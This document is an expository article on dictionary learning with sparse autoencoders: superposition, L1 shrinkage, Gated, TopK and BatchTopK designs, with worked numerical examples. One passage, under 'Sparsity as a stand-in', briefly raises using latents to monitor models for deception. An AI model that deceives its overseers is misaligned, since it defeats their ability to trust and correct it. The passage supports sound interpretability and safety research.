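# Sparsity penalties and description length in dictionary learning on neural activations

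## Why a dictionary of activations needs a preference for sparsity

Dictionary learning methods represent data as sums of a few standard pieces from a large set. Researchers apply them to the internal states of neural networks, hoping that each piece will match a concept the network uses, such as Arabic script or a reference to a court case. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the states of a larger one from a few pieces at a time. Training balances the accuracy of the reconstruction against the number or size of the pieces used, and the preference for fewer or smaller pieces affects the result more than one might expect.

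A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, for each token. In some layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, but interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

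### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be the right one. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a property of its input, a feature, by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation vector. The stock example, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, repeat, comes from word embeddings: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is the vector for "queen". Written out, with feature values f₁, f₂, … and directions a₁, a₂, …, the hypothesis is

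x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + f₃a₃ + …

where x is the activation vector. How much of a network fits this form is in dispute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate a strong version, on which every concept has such a direction, from a weak one, on which only some do. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. Days and months, for instance, seem to lie on circles in some models, and a circle needs a plane rather than a single direction.

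Superposition is the further idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It sounds impossible, since a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but the directions need not be perpendicular if the features are rarely present together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a worked example with three features in two dimensions. Put the directions at 120° to one another:

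a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). We read a feature's value back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. This correctly gives 1 for feature 1, but it gives −0.5 for each of the others, which should be 0. These false readings are called interference, and they occur because the directions overlap. Here they are negative, so replacing negative readings with zero makes all three readings exactly right.

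The trick depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. With features 1 and 2 both at value 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the same rule are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is the right pair at half strength. With all three at value 1, the arrows cancel and the vector is (0, 0). Having no features present gives the same vector, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

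Trained networks do learn arrangements of this kind, at least small ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can also arise in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

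### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If superposition is right, the task is to recover the directions a₁, a₂, … and the feature values from activation vectors alone. An SAE makes the attempt in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a matrix, b a list of offsets, and ReLU the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

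x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in activation space, c is an offset that is the same for every input, and training adjusts E, b, c and the d's together. A latent is one entry of this learned dictionary, consisting of a direction and a rule for when it fires. The term is separate from "feature" because whether a latent corresponds to one of the network's features has to be established.

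The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, m. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. L0 is the number of latents with a nonzero value on an input, usually averaged over many inputs, and L1 is the sum of the absolute values, |z₁| + … + |zₘ|. The reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². Explained variance puts this error on a common scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the average squared distance of activation vectors from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0.

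The first SAEs on language models minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

with λ a number the researcher picks. Their designers penalised L1 rather than L0 because L0 changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow; the substitution has a cost of its own, since L1 also pulls down the values of the latents that remain active. The decoder directions normally have length 1. Otherwise training could halve every z, double every d, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

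### Why reconstruction cannot choose the dictionary

If λ is zero, there is no sparsity penalty, and a dictionary can reconstruct any activation vector exactly by using two latents for each axis of the activation space, one pointing each way. If the vector has a 3 in its first position, the latent pointing up the first axis takes the value 3 and its partner takes 0; for a −3, the roles swap. Explained variance is 1, but we learn nothing from the dictionary because its latents are just the neurons split by sign. Rotating all the axes together gives another perfect dictionary with different directions. Infinitely many dictionaries can be made this way, and they all have zero reconstruction error.

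In some layers, nothing about the network itself singles out one set of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix, and the next weights by its inverse, can change every coordinate without changing the model's behavior.

The three features in the plane illustrate how a preference for sparsity can decide between dictionaries that reconstruct the inputs equally well. Suppose each input contains exactly one feature, always with value 1. One dictionary has three latents, along a₁, a₂ and a₃. Another has four latents, one in each direction along the horizontal and vertical axes. Both reconstruct every input without error.

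| Feature present | Activation vector | L0, three latents at 120° | L1, three latents at 120° | L0, four latents on the axes | L1, four latents on the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.24 |

By either measure of sparsity the dictionary built from the true features wins, and it wins only because of the extra term.

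Even with the right dictionary, reconstruction does not determine the coefficients. The three arrows sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) both give the vector (1, 0). A preference for sparsity selects (1, 0, 0), which has only one active latent. This ambiguity generally arises when a dictionary has more latents than the space has dimensions, and sparsity does not always remove it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves an impossibility theorem showing that even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the sparse values undetermined unless the dictionary meets further conditions.

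An experiment on a real model supports the same conclusion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave the language model Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the natural next word is "Bob". They then overwrote latents, a few at a time, with their values from a version of the sentence that had another name in place of Bob, and measured how close the model's output came to its output on that version. SAEs with a sparsity penalty needed fewer edits to get equally close than principal component analysis, a standard method that picks perpendicular directions of greatest variance. An autoencoder trained without the penalty had no such advantage. The result covers one narrow task, but it suggests that the penalty contributes something that training for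 reconstruction alone does not.

### From images of nature to language models

The preference for sparsity is much older than language models. *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, lists among its general assumptions about the world that only a small fraction of the possible factors are relevant to any given observation. It credits Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1996 looked for a dictionary that could rebuild patches of natural images from a few entries at a time. The entries they found resembled the response patterns of cells in the primary visual cortex, even though nothing in the objective referred to brains.

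Sparse coding has no encoder. For each new input, it runs a separate optimisation to find the values that minimise reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. This search can weigh overlapping entries against one another and zero all but the most appropriate, but it requires extra computation for every input. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through the encoder. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE because it scales to very large datasets (they used 8 billion activation vectors) and because they worried that an iterative search would recover information that the network's own layers, which are about as simple as an SAE's encoder, could not extract.

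They had also tried to avoid the problem by training networks whose neurons were sparse from the start. This failed, and they explained why using a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Sparse activity is therefore not enough to give each unit a single concept, because the rest of the objective can favor polysemantic units. An SAE's squared error does not favor them in this way.

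Two groups brought SAEs on language models to wide attention in 2023, building on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. One group, Cunningham and colleagues, worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, in two small Pythia models. They found latents easier to describe in words than neurons or principal components, though the advantage shrank in later layers. But replacing the real activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

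Bricken and colleagues examined individual latents from a one-layer transformer in detail. One fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. Removing its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron played the same role. This effect on the model's predictions is better evidence than a clear label, because SAE training never uses the model's output. However, it is evidence about only one latent, which the researchers picked because it was easy to check.

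### Sparsity as a stand-in

If latents were a model's own concepts, AI alignment researchers could watch for the ones involved in deception, or change them. Cunningham and colleagues cite the more ambitious goal of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would support a guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously. These goals require latents that correspond to what the model uses, but no term in the training objective measures that. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, asks whether an SAE finds features the network uses or only a new coordinate system in which activations are easier to describe.

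The sparsest dictionary can differ from the underlying features even in two dimensions. Suppose features 1 and 2 nearly always occur together, each with value 1. Their sum, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so a single latent in that direction reconstructs it with an L0 and L1 of 1, while separate latents for the two features would give an L0 and L1 of 2. The sparser dictionary therefore merges the features. Setting aside what an encoder can compute, only the limit on width prevents the sparsest dictionary from having a separate latent for every activation vector in the dataset.

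Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a preference for economy can separate features that often occur together. They suggest that someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then also need "nosidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone, which makes "tree" and "sidewalk" the more economical words. They turn this argument into a theorem under conditions on the data and the dictionary. The argument is good, but only for features that sometimes occur apart.

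It is also unclear how much sparsity to ask for. When Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, the number of active latents traded off smoothly against unexplained variance, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice of λ. They took this as some evidence that no single correct sparse decomposition exists. The evidence is fairly weak, because a network with definite features of gradually declining importance could produce the same smooth curve.

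Three faults recur in trained dictionaries. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent, typically as the dictionary gets wider. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on special cases that a more specific latent has taken over. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not fire on "short" because another latent covers that word. A dead latent does not fire on any input in a large sample.

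## The L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes

Gradient-based training cannot minimise L0 directly because L0 changes only in jumps. Searching through the possible sets of active latents is also impractical. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for large dictionaries.

L1 is the standard substitute for L0, the count of active latents. It falls by 0.1 when an active latent's value falls by 0.1, so it gives every active latent a nonzero gradient. It is also convex, so for a fixed dictionary, any local minimum of error plus L1 is a global minimum. But L1 tracks L0 only loosely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mention cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and L1 by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

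### Soft thresholding

A single latent is enough to show what the penalty does to the values. Suppose the activation vector points along the latent's direction, which has length 1. Let x be the vector's size (a single number here) and z the latent's value. The loss is

(x − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

and its slope with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ. The slope is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is less than λ/2, that value would be negative, and the best allowed choice is z = 0. So

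z = x − λ/2 if x > λ/2, and z = 0 otherwise.

This rule is called soft thresholding. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, it gives z = 0.9. The correct value, z = 1, has no error but a penalty of 0.2, so its total loss is 0.2. At z = 0.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Close to the correct value, the error grows with the square of the shortfall while the penalty falls in proportion to it, so some shortfall always lowers the loss. The penalty therefore makes every active latent smaller than its correct value, which is called shrinkage.

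| True size x | Latent's value z (λ = 0.2) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2% |

Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey derived the same constant deduction in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a 2024 post that drew attention to the problem. The deduction distorts comparisons between latents. In the table, true sizes of 0.3 and 0.2 have a ratio of 1.5, but the reported values have a ratio of 2, so no single scaling factor can correct both.

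Adding λ/2 back to every active latent would correct the shrinkage only if the latents' directions were perpendicular. With λ = 0.2, the latents for two perpendicular features of value 1 would each shrink by 0.1. If the features are instead at 120° to each other, the errors from shrinking both latents partly cancel in the reconstruction. Shrinkage then adds less reconstruction error, so each latent shrinks by 0.2 at the optimum. At 60° the errors reinforce each other, and each latent shrinks by only 0.067.

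The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation vector quadruples the squared error but only doubles L1, so the same λ has less effect. Anthropic therefore rescales its data to a standard average length before training. For dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on a one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 lowered L0 from about 100 to 39 to 20, while the normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.031 to 0.066 to 0.131. Some of that rise comes from shrinkage, which grows with λ, and some from the loss of weaker latents.

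Bal measured shrinkage separately, using a toy network that compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. The experiment compared an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents and has no penalty on their size. Both used about four latents per input. Bal froze the choice of active latents and adjusted only their values to minimise the error. The L1 SAE's values rose by 22.5% on average, and its error fell by 91.2%. The TopK SAE's values barely changed on average (−0.05%), but its error still fell by 64.8%, so some of the L1 SAE's improvement probably didn't come from correcting shrinkage. The consistent rise in the L1 SAE's values is therefore better evidence of shrinkage than the drop in its error.

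### The scaling loophole

The λ/2 reduction in each activation depends on the decoder direction having length 1. Without this or a similar constraint, training can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions in proportion. More rescaling always lowers the objective further, so it has no minimum and the penalty no longer promotes sparsity.

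Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The alternative is to let the lengths vary and charge for them:

λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)

Halving z and doubling d now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic adopted this version in April 2024 and considered it the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used it to train SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

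Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that an objective that weights the L1 penalty by each direction's length has the same optima, up to scaling, as one that fixes the lengths at 1. Dividing each direction in a length-weighted solution by its length, and multiplying that latent's values by the same number, gives every direction length 1 without changing the reconstruction or the penalty. An SAE's encoder can make this adjustment too, because multiplying a latent's encoder weights and offset by a positive number multiplies its ReLU output by that number. Any gain from switching to the length-weighted penalty must therefore come from easier optimisation. It is hard to say how large that gain was, because Anthropic did not test each of its changes separately.

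The same argument applies to a third objective, which penalizes activations and directions separately. For a latent with direction length w and total activation s over the dataset, let the penalty be proportional to w² + s². Multiplying the direction by a factor t and dividing the activations by t changes this sum to t²w² + s²/t², which is smallest when t² = s/w. The minimum is 2ws, which is proportional to the same length-weighted L1 penalty.

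Neither remedy addresses shrinkage, and Anthropic still listed it as a problem after the change. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, avoid it with a different measure of sparsity. For each latent, they divide the L1 norm of its values across many inputs by the square root of the sum of their squares, after subtracting a learned offset. Halving all these numbers doesn't change the ratio, so making activations uniformly smaller doesn't reduce the penalty.

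### L1 as a Laplace prior

There is also a probabilistic reading of L1, which helps to explain why the deduction is constant. Suppose that each activation vector is a weighted sum of the decoder directions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Suppose also that, before seeing the vector, we expect each latent's value to follow a density proportional to e^(−αz) for z ≥ 0. This is the positive half of a Laplace distribution. The most probable latent values, given the vector, are those that minimise

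‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + α(z₁ + … + zₘ)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the usual SAE objective, with λ = 2σ²α. For example, a noise variance of 0.1 and α = 1 give the λ of 0.2 used above. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) states this equivalence for latent-variable models in general, and *Convex Coding* (2012) describes sparse coding with unit-length directions in the same terms.

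If the L1 penalty is read as a prior on z, shrinkage follows correctly from a doubtful assumption. The prior density falls by the same factor for each unit increase in z, so a value of 5 is pulled toward zero as strongly as a value of 0.2. If most features are either absent or clearly present, this prior is wrong for the ones that are present.

The Laplace prior also describes inactive latents poorly. It is a continuous density, so it gives zero probability to any exact value, including 0, and a random draw from it would leave every latent at least slightly active. Exact zeros appear only because we pick the single most probable value. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) argues that the Laplace prior expresses sparsity only weakly, and instead uses a "spike and slab" prior, which mixes a spike at exactly zero with a Laplace part. This represents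 sparsity better, but the spike has infinite density, so the most probable value is zero whatever the data. The method therefore has to sample from plausible values instead of picking the most probable one.

Summing a separate penalty for each latent also amounts to assuming that the latents are independent, because a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that this assumption makes the ordinary SAE a poor match for activations with structure across time or space, such as those for neighbouring parts of an image.

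### Gated SAEs

An ordinary encoder cannot avoid shrinkage by ignoring the penalty on strong values. In the one-latent case, soft thresholding is exactly a ReLU with an offset of −λ/2, and the offset that silences weak readings also lowers strong ones. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, responded by separating the decision to fire from the estimate of size. For each latent, a Gated SAE computes

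gate: g = w·x + b

magnitude: u = ReLU(eʳ(w·x) + b′)

where x is again the activation vector, less the decoder's offset. The latent's value is u if g is positive and 0 otherwise. Both readings share the weights w, so the design adds only two numbers per latent, and the L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of g.

An on-off switch has no useful slope, so training the gate requires a second reconstruction error, computed by rebuilding the activation vector from the positive gate readings alone. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot alter the dictionary. In the one-latent example, the gate is trained on the same trade-off as before and settles at g = x − 0.1, which is positive when x exceeds 0.1. The magnitude is trained only on the main reconstruction error and settles at u = x. An input of 1 therefore gives a value of 1, and an input of 0.05 still gives 0. The combined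 rule leaves values above a threshold unchanged, as does JumpReLU, which later SAEs used with a learned threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and ordinary SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents because Gated SAEs take more computation to train. At many sites, the Gated SAEs preserved the model's text predictions equally well with half the L0. The researchers measured shrinkage with γ, the divisor that brings the reconstructions closest to the originals. In the example with x = 1 and z = 0.9, γ is 0.9. For ordinary SAEs, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose, while for Gated SAEs it stayed near 1.

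Correcting the latents' magnitudes explains only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. The L1 penalty seems to have led to worse directions as well. Letting the gate's reconstruction term alter the decoder also hurt performance, which is consistent with this. However, ordinary SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly, and the researchers concede that pruning these might close some of the gap.

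Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. Raters scored each latent 0, 1 or 2 for interpretability without knowing which kind of SAE it came from, and Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Anthropic also found better reconstruction, reporting in June 2024 that both Gated and TopK SAEs significantly outperformed its L1 SAEs, by similar margins.

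### Where L1 survives

By January 2025, Anthropic had replaced the L1 penalty in its own training method. Its *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a JumpReLU SAE whose penalty for each latent is proportional to tanh(4z‖d‖), which levels off as z grows. For a direction of length 1, the slope is 4 near zero but only about 0.005 at z = 1, so the penalty barely shrinks strong latents. It still weights each latent by its decoder length. L1 and Gated SAEs remain available in the open-source library SAELens, whose guide, Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, lists both alongside the newer kinds.

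Researchers in 2026 still use L1 as a baseline and as a starting point for new penalties. *Aligned Training* (2026) combines its own method with p-annealing, which penalises zᵖ instead of z and moves p toward 0 during training. At p = 0.5, the penalty's slope at z = 4 is 0.25, compared with 1 for L1. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varies the penalty between latents and gives a low rate to those that are usually strong. Reducing the rate to a tenth would cut the deduction in the one-latent example from 0.1 to 0.01. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) extends the gated design to latents that can take negative values and, like the original, applies an L1-style penalty only to the gate.

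An L1 penalty can also favor one reconstruction over another when both satisfy a limit on the number of active latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few enormous values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Suppose the activation vector has size 10 in that direction. One latent pointing the same way can reconstruct it with a value of 10. Two latents tilted 60° to either side can also reconstruct it, because their sideways parts cancel, but each needs a value of 10, for a total L1 of 20. A TopK SAE that allows 64 active latents permits both solutions and doesn't favor the first, whereas an L1 penalty is twice as large for the second.

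Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and identified the 50 latents in each whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. On average, 6.4% of these had a close match in another run. Adding a small L1 term raised this to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in L0 or in the error outside the dominant direction. But agreement between runs does not make the latents correct. With the L1 term, the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and such latents still made up 73% of the top 50.

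## TopK and BatchTopK: fixing the number of active latents

A researcher training a TopK SAE sets the number of active latents, k, directly, rather than adjusting λ and retraining until L0 is close to the target, as L1 and Gated SAEs require.

### How the encoder works

The encoder first subtracts the decoder's offset c from the activation vector and multiplies the result by the encoder matrix E. This gives every latent a score, called its pre-activation. The encoder then keeps the k largest scores and replaces the others with zero:

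z = TopK(E(x − c))

With k = 2, pre-activations of [3, 2.9, 2.8, 0.1] become [3, 2.9, 0, 0]. The decoder adds up the directions of the two active latents as before, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² with no sparsity penalty. Many implementations also apply a ReLU, in case fewer than k pre-activations are positive.

The choice of latents changes discontinuously, as L0 does, but training no longer needs a gradient for it. With the k latents fixed, the reconstruction depends smoothly on their weights, and gradients pass only through those latents. Latents that never reach the top k therefore receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so most TopK SAEs add an auxiliary loss to revive them.

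Removing the penalty also removes shrinkage. In the one-latent example, the loss is now (x − z)², which is smallest at z = x, so true sizes of 0.2 and 5 are recovered exactly. The length of the decoder directions still matters, but now because doubling a latent's encoder weights and halving the length of its decoder direction would move it up the ranking without changing its contribution to the reconstruction. Fixing every direction at length 1 keeps the scores comparable.

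### From handwritten digits to GPT-4

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced the method and applied it to images. Their encoder shared the decoder's weights and had no ReLU, so selecting the top k latents was the network's only nonlinear step. They trained dictionaries of 1,000 latents on handwritten digits, then trained a simple classifier on the latents. The classifier misclassified 1.35% of digits with k = 25, compared with 7.2% for a classifier trained on raw pixels. With k = 10 the error rose to 2.10%, because the dictionary entries no longer divided the digits into parts.

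Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which the selection is correct. Suppose an input is an exact sum of k dictionary directions of length 1, with values between z_min and z_max, and let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two directions in the dictionary. Interference can shift any reading by at most kμz_max. A latent that belongs in the sum therefore reads at least z_min − kμz_max, and one that doesn't belong reads at most kμz_max. The top k are the right ones if

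kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max)

For 32 equally strong features, the theorem requires μ to be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. This is too strict for the dictionaries trained on language models. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and among any 32,768 directions in that space, some pair must have an absolute dot product of at least 0.036 (the Welch bound). The selection may still be right most of the time, since interference from different features partly cancels, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

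Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. On GPT-2 small, their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs with the same L0, and the advantage grew with width. They trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the latents were dead. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with this dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the resulting increase in prediction loss with the increase from setting the layer's activations to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the first measure because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even poor reconstructions score well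 on the second.

They also tested for shrinkage by re-optimising the values of the active latents, as Bal later did. The values tended to rise in L1 SAEs but moved in no consistent direction in TopK SAEs. This adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two, so TopK, like the Gated SAE, seems to improve more than just the latents' magnitudes. There was also some evidence that TopK latents were cleaner. Explanations made of short token patterns captured at least 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations in TopK SAEs as in L1 SAEs, with slightly lower precision. But when activations were sampled at random, many of the GPT-4 latents still didn't respond to a single concept.

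TopK remains in wide use. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with k fixed at 50 or 100, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also lists the Llama Scope collection as TopK. Outside language, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a TopK SAE with k = 32 on GraphCast, a weather forecasting network. One of its 4,096 latents detects tropical cyclones with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

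### What a fixed budget costs

TopK allows the same number of active latents for every input. The GraphCast dictionary allows 32 for a point in calm air and for one inside a hurricane, and in a language model, a comma gets as many as a technical term. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and wrote that they would rather constrain the average L0 than the L0 of each token.

TopK SAEs also adapt to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the error improved slightly at first and then became much worse, probably because training never corrects the values of latents ranked below k, so they add noise when a larger k includes them. Adding a second reconstruction error to the training loss, computed with 4k latents and weighted one-eighth as much as the first, fixed this but made the SAE slightly worse at the original k.

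*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) reintroduces an L1 penalty on only the unselected latents, so the values of the selected latents don't shrink on that input. On embeddings from three image models, this made the images that activate a latent more similar to one another, with almost no change in reconstruction. The gain varied widely. With k = 32 on ImageNet, the average similarity score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for one model but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for another.

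Ranking also makes each latent's firing depend on the scores of all the others. In the example above, the third latent has a score of 2.8 but doesn't fire because two others scored slightly more. If small changes in wording reorder such close scores, a latent could stop firing even though the sentence's meaning hasn't changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on GPT-2 by measuring how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase. For rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), the rate fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128, although reconstruction improved. Changing the width had little effect. Active latents with scores closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time.

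The pattern is consistent with close rankings causing the dropouts, but any cutoff, including a fixed threshold, makes borderline latents unreliable. Some dropouts also have causes other than rank. At large k the kth-highest score is often negative, so the ReLU can zero a latent even if no other latent overtakes it. A latent that represents a particular word should also stop firing when the paraphrase removes that word.

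### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs. For a batch of b inputs, the encoder keeps the b × k largest values wherever they occur. With two inputs and k = 2, it keeps four:

| Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1] | 5, 0.3 | 5 |
| [3, 2.9, 2.8, 0.1] | 3, 2.9 | 3, 2.9, 2.8 |

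Both rules use two latents per input on average. Suppose the latents' directions are perpendicular and all the scores are correct, so that dropping a value v adds v² to the squared error. The total squared error is then 7.90 for TopK, nearly all of it from dropping the 2.8, and 0.15 for BatchTopK.

TopK keeps a latent that reduces squared error by 0.09 on the first input but drops one that would reduce it by 7.84 on the second, so in effect each input has its own threshold for keeping a latent. BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole batch, here anything between 0.09 and 7.84, and keeps every latent that reduces the error by more than that. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows formally that TopK corresponds to a separate Lagrange multiplier for each input, and BatchTopK to a common multiplier for the batch.

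But whether a latent is active now depends on which other inputs are in the batch. If the second input shared a batch with [6, 5.5, 5, 4.9], the four largest values would all come from the other input, and the second input would have no active latents. Alone in a batch, it would have two, because BatchTopK with one input is just TopK. To remove this dependence, the encoder switches to a fixed global threshold after training, as Barez and colleagues note. Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold to the average, over many batches, of the smallest positive value that survives in each batch. If that average were 2.7, the encoder would keep 5 from the first input and 3, 2.9 and 2.8 from the second. The resulting encoder is a JumpReLU with a single threshold shared by all latents.

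With this fix, L0 is no longer exact. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) reports tests in which a BatchTopK SAE trained with k = 140 on embeddings from the image model CLIP used 152.8 latents on average at inference, and one trained with k = 80 on the language model Gemma-2-2B used 75.6. The CLIP test used different images from those in training, which may account for some of the increase.

Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token under BatchTopK ranged from one to more than 80. A cluster near the low end consisted of the marker that begins each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. The gain may be small, however. In the Gemma tests by Stępień and colleagues, the share of variance explained by the two rules differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at every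 k, though BatchTopK used slightly fewer latents.

A large value is also not necessarily an informative one. Ignoring offsets, doubling an activation vector doubles all its scores. TopK still selects the same latents, but BatchTopK selects more for that input, even though it contains no new features. Rescaling all inputs to the same length, as Gao and colleagues did for TopK, would prevent this. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about latents, calling BatchTopK an "activation lottery" in which rare latents with very large values crowd out steadier ones. Their alternative first scores each latent over the whole batch, for instance by the size of its values, then chooses active latents only from among the highest-scoring ones.

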